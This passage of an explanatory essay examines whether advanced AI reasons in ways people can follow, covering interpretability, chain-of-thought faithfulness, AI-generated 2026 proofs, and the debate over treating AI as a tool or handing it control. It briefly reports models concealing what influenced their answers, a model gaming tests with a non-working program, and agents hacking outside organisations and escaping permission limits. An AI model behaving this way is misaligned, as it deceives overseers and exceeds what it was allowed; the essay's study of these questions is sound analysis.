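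This also helps explain the other findings. Models learn from human writing, which would explain why they pick up human concepts and, with Centaur's extra training, human choices. But training rewards any internal method that works. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the months experiment, points out that training favours reusing one adding mechanism for numbers, weekdays and months because a network has a limited number of adjustable parts. People who learned the months as a song did not have to economise in this way.

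### How much can researchers see?

Most of the evidence about internal steps comes from a few successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those capture a small fraction of what happens inside the model. They found signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed it. Their replacement model also leaves out how attention, which moves information between words, selects which words to draw on. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular signals in Llama ten times as strong to control its answers reliably, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect those answers.

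Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes his team's shift to a more practical approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with safety tasks that it can test on current models.

Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this. It has also found what it calls a workspace, which holds content that never appears in the model's output. The company says describing a model's workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. But a fluent translation can be wrong, just as Claude's explanation of how it added numbers was, so researchers have to check it by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

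The models that researchers have traced in most detail are also small or old. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and Llama 3.1 8B was never among the most capable models. Both did these sums without writing out any steps, while the best current models write long chains of thought before they answer. Nobody has published a comparable step-by-step account of how a model such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra solves a hard problem.

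## Might future systems reason in ways people cannot follow?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in an odd way, but people can follow the method once researchers explain it. More capable systems might reach conclusions in ways that people could not follow even with an explanation. Philosophers raised this possibility long before language models existed, when they asked how many kinds of mind there could be.

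### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the many separate abilities in which infants, adults, chimpanzees and machines differ. He rejected the idea of a single line between things with minds and things without them. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London drew one such map in *Conscious Exotica* (2016), with likeness to humans on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. His map allows for beings that are conscious but very unlike people.

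Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to AI in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible minds, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Human minds are a tiny fraction of these possible minds.

The argument shows that an intelligent system need not think as people do. It doesn't show that any particular system is likely to think differently, because engineers don't pick minds at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet libraries contain very little gibberish. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on trillions of words of human writing is searching among possible minds close to human ones.

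How close is less clear, because a model can predict human text without working as its writers did. Yudkowsky's *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the page started with the primes and multiplied them. A model reading the page sees the product first, so it would have to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder. This is another reason to expect human text to shape a model's concepts more than its internal methods.

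### Unfamiliar, too long or beyond human grasp

People may fail to follow reasoning for three reasons. It may be unfamiliar, in which case an expert can learn it with some teaching. It may be too long, even though every step is simple. Or it may be beyond human grasp, even with unlimited time and the best possible explanation.

Length alone can prevent people from following a piece of reasoning. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude ran to 17.4 million lines of computer code. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 16 years to finish it. The shortest version so far has 76,000 lines, which would take less than four weeks at the same pace.

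Philosophers disagree about whether anything is beyond human grasp. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that every kind of mind has limits. A rat can't understand some things that a monkey can, and he saw no reason why humans should be an exception. The physicist David Deutsch rejected this kind of argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people can understand anything that can be explained, and that their only limits are speed and memory, which they can extend with paper and computers.

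Deutsch is right that a person with enough paper can follow any single step. But someone could work through every multiplication in a language model by hand and still not know why it produced one word rather than another. Understanding seems to need a summary short enough to keep in mind, and nobody has shown that every correct line of reasoning has one. Even repeated failures by experts to understand an argument would not prove that it is beyond them, since they may only lack a good teacher.

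### What could make AI reasoning less like ours?

Reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer, so a model earns the same reward for clear and garbled reasoning if both lead to the same result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way without first showing it worked examples. The model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and switched between languages. For the version intended for users, DeepSeek started with readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate.

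A more radical change would be for models to stop reasoning in words. Every language model already computes with internal numbers between one token and the next, but it has to choose a token before it can continue. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues, mainly at Meta, removed that requirement with a method called Coconut. It feeds the list of numbers that the model would have used to choose a token straight back in as the next input. The model repeats this several times before it returns to words.

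The list can hold much more information than a word. Coconut used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Choosing one token conveys at most log₂(50,257), or about 16 bits, while the internal list has 768 numbers. The researchers found that one list could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a model that writes in words usually has to commit to one.

Reasoning internally helped Coconut most on a logic test full of dead ends, where it got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for the same model reasoning in words. On school mathematics problems it did worse, scoring 34% against 43%. The model depended on human language to learn the method. Hao and colleagues first trained it on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with internal ones a few at a time. Without that gradual replacement, it did no better than a model that answered immediately.

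Two years later, the leading models still do their long reasoning in text, as far as their developers have disclosed. Coconut's internal steps are slow to train because each has to wait for the one before, whereas a model can learn from all the words of a written solution in parallel. Developers also lose a written record that they use to find mistakes. A company that overcame these practical obstacles might gain a lot. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company switches to a similar method in March 2027.

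Systems could also move away from human reasoning by learning from experience. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought. They expect agents that learn mostly by acting in the world to find better ways to think. This remains a prediction for language-based agents, most of which start from a model trained on human text, even when they later practise on problems they set themselves.

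### What could keep it close to ours?

Machines learn from human data, and they also face many of the same problems as people. Anyone building a bridge has to deal with weight and wind, and there are only so many good ways to do it. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general version of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains far too many molecules to track, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on anything outside the container. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to discover such summaries because the summaries keep the information needed to predict effects elsewhere and discard nearly everything else.

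Models' agreement about which things are similar, described in the previous section, gives the hypothesis some support. But this agreement is about categories, such as temperature or dog. Two reasoners can share all their categories and still combine them differently, as people and Llama 3.1 8B do when they count months.

Explanations are useful to machines too. When one copy of a model hands part of a job to another, it has to describe what it has done, and today it usually does so in ordinary language. Customers and engineers also prefer work they can check. This creates some pressure to keep explanations readable, but the pressure is limited because an explanation that is good enough for another copy of the same model may be useless to a person.

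### What Go and chess players learned from machines

A famous example of unfamiliar machine reasoning comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to several expert commentators. The program, which had started by studying human games, estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

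Professional Go players then learned from the machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). The quality of play, as judged by an AI program, barely changed for decades but rose after AlphaGo, and players tried more new moves. People could therefore learn at least part of the reasoning that had surprised the world's best players.

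AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is a better test because it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that it had and people lacked, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that separated the line of play it preferred from a worse one it had considered. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
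2. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions.
3. They dropped concepts that described human games as well as they described AlphaZero's own.
4. They tried to teach the rest to four leading grandmasters. Each player attempted some puzzles, studied others alongside AlphaZero's moves, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four scored higher on the last set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points, without anyone explaining the concepts to them in words. The sample is tiny, and practice alone may account for part of the improvement, but the result suggests that experts can pick up some of what a machine learned by itself. The second step limits how far the result extends, because keeping only what a weaker network could learn removed the ideas that were most likely to be beyond people.

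### Did mathematicians come to understand the proofs of 2026?

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' own move 37. Mathematics should be the best place to find reasoning that people can't follow, because machines have now done work there that the best humans had failed to do. A finished proof shows why a theorem is true and what kind of argument the system can produce, but it is only indirect evidence of how the system reasoned, because it omits the search that led to it.

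The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, may be the strangest argument so far. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do is as hard as the hardest problems in a large and important class. Researchers usually approach such questions with a code, a redundant way of writing a proposed solution that lets a checker detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called the proof's code "completely new" and "bizarre", and its recursive construction "alien craziness".

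Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out using that work in this way. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for precise statements about one component, it assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper. She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist. Her comments, made within a day of the release, describe an unfamiliar idea, terribly explained. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result on the problem when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

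Many of the 722 papers that OpenAI released that day were poorly written. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* quotes Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics, who found new ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile but thought it unnecessarily hard to read. The black-hole specialist Mihalis Dafermos found several papers too vague for anyone to check. Both were criticizing the writing, so their complaints are little evidence of whether people could understand a well-written version.

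#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published his proof on 20 November in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day.

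People were certain the theorem was true well before they understood why. Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on computer-checked mathematics, said at the time that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Alpöge admitted that even he didn't understand every argument, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Much of the proof's length had little to do with the main idea. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Only one of the 175,188 files contained any comments. Volunteers tried deleting code that the theorem didn't use, but this removed at most 8%, and the shortened version never ran.

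Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic did far better by having Claude rewrite the proof. They expanded its definitions into one long, flat argument, so that redundant steps from different files appeared side by side. They then simplified that argument, replaced some sections with new reasoning, and condensed it again. Mathematicians, also with AI's help, then began writing accounts of the proof for human readers.

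| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| Original proof, 20 November | 17.4 million lines of code |
| Readable rewrite with a guide, 25 November | about 300,000 lines |
| Compact rewrite, 25 November | about 76,000 lines |
| Exposition by Michael Rubinstein, still incomplete | 265 pages |
| Account by Jimmie Adriazola, which lists the steps it takes on trust | 73 pages |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages |
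| Note on the central argument by Olga Holtz, 2 December | 6 pages |

The central idea now looks like something a specialist can learn. Rubinstein explains the argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument constructs mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large, and this conflict restricts how unevenly the primes can be distributed. Holtz, a professor at Berkeley, set out the core of the logic in her six pages, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

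The proof also builds on human work, an argument by Sergei Stepanov for a related problem that depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated one with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the astonishing part was Claude's suggestion for how many lifts to chain together. Claude proposed using √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. A person can understand that suggestion, although few would have dared to make it.

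In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching further than any human could. Zador is not a mathematician, though, and the link Rubinstein describes between primes, elliptic curves and theta functions may be the kind of new connection Tao had in mind.

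However, the Fields medallist James Maynard said that nobody yet understood the whole proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that several intermediate results in Rubinstein's long exposition still lack proofs that researchers can readily understand. But two weeks is very little time for a result of this size, and understanding has advanced quickly enough for the company Axiom to have already extended the method to a broader family of problems.

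#### Other proofs

OpenAI's proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which puts a central theory of particle physics on a firm mathematical footing, seems hard to follow mainly because it is long. Five outside physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code proved the right statement. But "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, they said, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Yet the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

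People quickly understood OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof in time to publish their commentary alongside it in May. Quanta Magazine reports that others substantially improved the result within weeks, which is strong evidence that they understood it.

Human proofs can be just as hard to follow. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that in 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure it was right. Alessandro Masullo's rival 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, was harder to trust than Claude's. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents found 293 false statements in Masullo's proof and showed that it depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis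 itself.

The proofs of 2026 contain unfamiliar ideas and far too many steps, but none has turned out to be beyond human understanding. They are also an unusually favourable case, because every proof in Lean breaks down into small steps that follow fixed rules, and anyone who shortens one can check at once that it still works. A system's plan for running a company or treating a disease would have no such structure, and people trying to simplify it could remove an essential part without noticing.

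### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Outside mathematics, the main record of a model's reasoning is its chain of thought. It needs to be legible, meaning that people can read it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. R1-Zero mixed languages, which made its chain of thought less legible. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it fluently explains a calculation that the model never did.

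In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

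In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR tested models with hints that took real work to interpret, and the models' written reasoning almost always showed that they had used them. A model can act on a simple hint without writing anything down, but it has to write out a long calculation, much as a person needs paper for long division. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to predict. Written reasoning is therefore most informative on difficult problems, but only as long as models have to work in words. With a method like Coconut, they could do the difficult part in internal numbers.

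Length is also a problem. In the research tests mentioned earlier, models produced about 500,000 tokens, or roughly 375,000 words, which would take a person 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Supervisors therefore have to rely on other models to read and summarise the text, and those summaries can be unfaithful too.

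## What is the case for treating advanced AI as a tool?

An AI system could be a tool even if people can't follow its reasoning, because people already use many things whose workings they can't follow. Nobody can trace how the decisions of millions of farmers, shippers and shoppers set the price of flour, yet a baker can use the price to decide how much to buy. The case for treating advanced AI as a tool combines a description of today's AI, a prediction about more capable systems and a recommendation about how people should treat both.

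### A new kind of library or market

In the best-known description of AI as a tool, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large model is a way for people to use what others have already worked out. Writing, print and internet search also pass on information, while markets, elections and bureaucracies condense it. The price of a loaf leaves out nearly everything about how it was made, and an election result leaves out nearly all the voters' reasons, but both let millions of people coordinate.

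A language model condenses an enormous body of text and lets people rework it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's drafts. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) adds that researchers with access to a model and its training text can trace some of its output to particular authors.

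On this view, chatbots seem like people because they resemble the invented characters storytellers have always used to pass on information. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. People also talk about markets and states as if they had intentions. Farrell and Shalizi consider it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

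On this view, the goals come from outside the model. The user makes a request, and the developer's training determines which responses are likely. Saying that a model "wants" something can therefore mislead. Suppose training rewarded a model for passing tests, and the model writes a program that passes every test but doesn't work. A developer who thinks the model wanted to cheat may look for a dishonest character instead of improving the tests.

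The description also draws attention to the people who own and run these systems. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over what AI leaves out and who gains from it, and they think stories about superintelligent agents distract from these conflicts.

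Parts of this description now seem out of date. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that AI was still very far from the abilities of an intelligent agent, which include acting on a changing world, revising one's model of it, and inventing new goals. The agents that spent eight days building an operating system acted on a changing world, at least inside a computer, and arguably revised their model of it. It is also hard to call Claude's suggestion of chaining a thousand theta lifts a summary of what other people had written. The description is more accurate about goals, because people set them in both cases. An Anthropic engineer asked for the operating system, and Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859.

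But training can give a model goals that nobody chose. If a model learns to pursue high scores when its user wants something else, it hardly matters to the user that the habit came from training rather than from the model itself.

Even if the description were entirely right, it wouldn't show that AI is a tool. A market has no purposes of its own, but it doesn't serve any one user's purposes either, and people often fail to control it. Farrell and colleagues give the example of the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks followed a few key variables, which looked stable, and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. The comparison with markets is a good argument that AI is not an agent, but a much weaker one that AI will do what its users intend.

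### Can people keep control by ordinary means?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should control. They mean this as a description, a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is the most distinctive part, and it depends on distinguishing a system's capability, meaning what it can do if someone lets it, from its power, meaning its ability to change things in the world.

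Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of advanced AI comes from its power, which people can limit without limiting its intelligence. They think the common argument that humans can't control something more intelligent than themselves overlooks this distinction. Developers increase a system's capability through research, but its power depends on the permissions, money and equipment that people give it, so the two needn't grow at the same rate. For example, a crude program with the right password can empty a bank account, which even a model that writes flawless payment instructions can't do without access to the bank.

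They would do this mostly with methods that engineers and managers already use, such as auditing, limited permissions and fail-safes. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers could allow it to prepare payments but not to add a supplier or change an account number. The company could also log every action, have an accountant check a sample, and stop all payments automatically once the day's total passed a limit. Stock exchanges adopted stronger automatic stops after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part. Most of these controls would work even if nobody could read the agent's reasoning, which makes them valuable if chains of thought become less informative.

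Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to be reluctant to give AI power where mistakes could do serious harm. They cite a program for detecting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the warning was of little use.

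If they are right, more and more human work will consist of controlling AI: deciding what it should do, watching it and checking the results. Narayanan doesn't expect this to happen by itself. In the July keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, he urged AI researchers to set clear boundaries around their own work. He said the political backlash against AI would grow if they accepted that AI would do most of that work. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" in which AI amplifies human skill instead of replacing it.

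The distinction between capability and power is sound, and any company can act on it today, but a system can gain power that nobody gave it. An agent that is good at finding software flaws may get past the restrictions on its own permissions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws first, but the controls then depend on defenders staying ahead.

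People may also give AI power too readily. A company whose agent pays suppliers without approval will work faster than one that waits for an accountant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that preventing a handover of control requires accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that recklessness is often bad for business. Some self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for example, have left the market. Their argument is good where failures are as visible as a car crash, but less convincing where supervision weakens gradually and nothing goes wrong for years.

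They say their prediction covers AI far more advanced than today's, but not superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2036 can accept nearly everything they say about the years before then and still be unsure whether any of these controls would hold afterwards.

### Who should answer for what a machine does?

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recommended treating robots as tools, using "slaves" to mean things that people own. She argued mainly that people are fully responsible for what a robot does, because they design, build, sell and operate it and determine its aims, even if only indirectly, by choosing how it learns. If society treats the robot as a person, its owner can say that the robot made the decision. But the robot has no money of its own to pay for any damage, and no punishment would matter to it.

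The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about deception. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 article in The Atlantic, he compared AI that passes for human in conversation to forged money. Forged notes harm even people who never accept one, because they make everyone less willing to trust real notes. Dennett wanted governments to ban making counterfeit people or passing them off as real, with severe penalties. He also wanted a technical safeguard like the hidden patterns on banknotes that let photocopiers detect money and block copying. Some years earlier, he had argued that the world needs intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

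The Vatican reached a similar conclusion from religious premises. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note from two of its departments issued in January 2025, treats AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. In this account, human intelligence involves having a body, relating to others and seeking truth and God, none of which a machine does. The note also holds that only people can be moral agents, so whoever makes a decision with AI's help remains responsible for it, and someone must be accountable at every stage.

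These recommendations depend much less on what AI is like than they seem to. Bryson's argument covers machines that learn their goals. Dennett held that a chess computer has beliefs and goals if attributing them is the best way to predict its moves. By that standard, many of today's agents have goals, but Dennett could accept this and still want to stop anyone from presenting an agent as a person. The Vatican's argument depends more on its description of AI, but someone who rejects the theology can still agree that a hospital should answer for the diagnoses it acts on.

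But holding someone responsible only works if that person has control. A nurse who approves 300 AI recommendations in a shift can't check them properly. Blaming the nurse for a bad one would be unfair and would protect the people who chose the system and set the pace. The recommendation to treat AI as a tool therefore needs something like Narayanan and Kapoor's controls, or it needs to place responsibility on makers and owners instead of on whoever gave the final approval.

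Treating AI as a tool would also be a mistake if the AI could suffer, because people could then harm it. Bryson answers that nobody should build a machine to which people would owe anything. That advice is reasonable, but developers can follow it only if they know which machines those are, and no accepted test identifies them.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about the recommendation in November. On the 22nd, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. He had also said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency would be a terrible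 sales pitch.

Neither man named Anthropic, but on 25 November Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, they think refusing it control would be irrational, or even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people should leave decisions to AI where lives or safety depend on them, though society would need time to adapt. Mills also reports Amodei's view that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well.

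In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei calls it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first for the same reason he opposes autocracy. Supporters of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, but he thinks people should keep their self-determination even if that promise is true.

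He favours much of the second, with exceptions. He may want limits on AI that builds its own successors, because it could improve faster than people can control. He would sometimes slow or stop uses that destroy many jobs, and he would be careful about using AI for safety research, because people may not be able to trust its work. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

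On this evidence, the executives disagree very little. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman's comments closely resemble Amodei's stated position. All three men say people should remain in charge, and all three companies sell agents that do longer and longer jobs with less supervision. Some Anthropic staff reportedly hold views that do differ, but Amodei rejects them as a way to run society.

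His distinction works well at the extremes. A self-driving car chooses every turn, but it is still a tool because the passenger chooses the destination and a company can answer for a crash. An AI that sets a country's budget is choosing the goals itself. Most of what governments and large companies do falls between these cases. Farrell and Shalizi draw on the political scientist Herbert Simon's account of how the US War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones. Such conflicts keep coming up as officials carry out a policy, even after leaders have set it, and no calculation can settle them objectively.

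An AI agent that ran a benefits office would face the same kind of choice. In Amodei's terms it would only be completing tasks, but thousands of times a month it would have to weigh speed against accuracy, or one family's need against a rule. A handover to AI could therefore happen one office at a time, without anyone proposing it.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which appeared on the day of Amodei's reply, raises a different objection. It argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has made that decision for everyone else. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta, whose leaders want people to control the future but haven't offered the public a vote on whether to build superintelligence.

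### Why "keep AI a tool" is a different claim from "AI is a tool"

The executives who most want people to stay in charge are far from sure that they will. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence that is a thousand times as capable as people in every field. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These limits, which would be unnecessary if AI were certain to remain a tool, would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

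The proposal partly addresses Amodei's complaint about slogans. OpenAI wants developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds, and it will publish its own progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity is calculated from pretraining loss, so Jared Kaplan's objection to limits based on that loss applies here too. Altman calls the plan a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

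Other people make the opposite mistake and stop trying to keep AI a tool because they predict it won't remain one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI company who expects a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the industry's "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture, he said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged his audience to reject it and later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

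One of the three conditions that make something a tool is that a person or company answers for what it does. People can secure this condition for AI simply by deciding to, just as they hold an owner responsible for a dog that has aims of its own. But no rule can change whether an AI has purposes of its own. Developers might be able to build very capable systems without any, but that is an engineering problem, and they could fail. So Bryson's recommendation can still be followed if AI agents turn out to have goals, unlike a plan that relies on their having none.

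Believing that AI is a tool can make the recommendation to treat it as one harder to follow. A manager who is sure that an agent is only a tool may supervise it no more closely than a spreadsheet, and may not bother with the restricted permissions, logs and automatic stops on which Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends. Managers have a much better reason to install these safeguards if they suspect that the agent might pursue something other than its assigned task.

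## What is the case against treating advanced AI as a tool?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Critics of the tool view say this shows that the most capable AI no longer serves only its users' purposes, while defenders say companies supervised their software badly. The dispute depends partly on what happened and partly on what it would take for a machine to have a purpose.

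### Testing for agency

Daniel Dennett held that a machine has goals if assuming so is the best way to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. Nobody can predict a chess computer's next move by following the current through its chips, but a decent player can predict that it will take an undefended queen. On this view, though, whether a machine has goals depends on what the observer knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring can predict its behaviour no better by assuming that it wants the room to be warm.

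*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, and proposes testing for this by experiment. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. A mouse that is after the cheese will head right. If the experimenters swap the odds and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will head left instead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

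Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. The chess engine and the coding agent below extend it to more capable systems.

| System | Change in what its actions do | Does it adapt without a redesign? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No, it still turns the heater on when the room is cold |
| Chess engine | Giving checkmate now loses the game | Only if someone updates its list of rules |
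| Coding agent | Running the tests now emails every customer | Usually, once it reads about the change |

The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, although the thermostat alone does not. The chess engine is a borderline case because updating its rules could count as either informing it or rebuilding it. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues expected most trained systems to fail the test because their settings are fixed after training. A coding agent's settings are also fixed, but it can learn about a change from a message or an error report and act on it immediately.

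A defender of the tool view can accept all of this, because the test shows that behaviour is directed at some outcome but not whose purposes that outcome serves. A hired accountant, for example, also passes the test while working for a client's purposes. Experimenters can use the same method to find out whose purposes a system serves, by changing what it is told about the user's wishes, the risk of harm or its own score and seeing which changes affect what it does.

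### What happened in 2026

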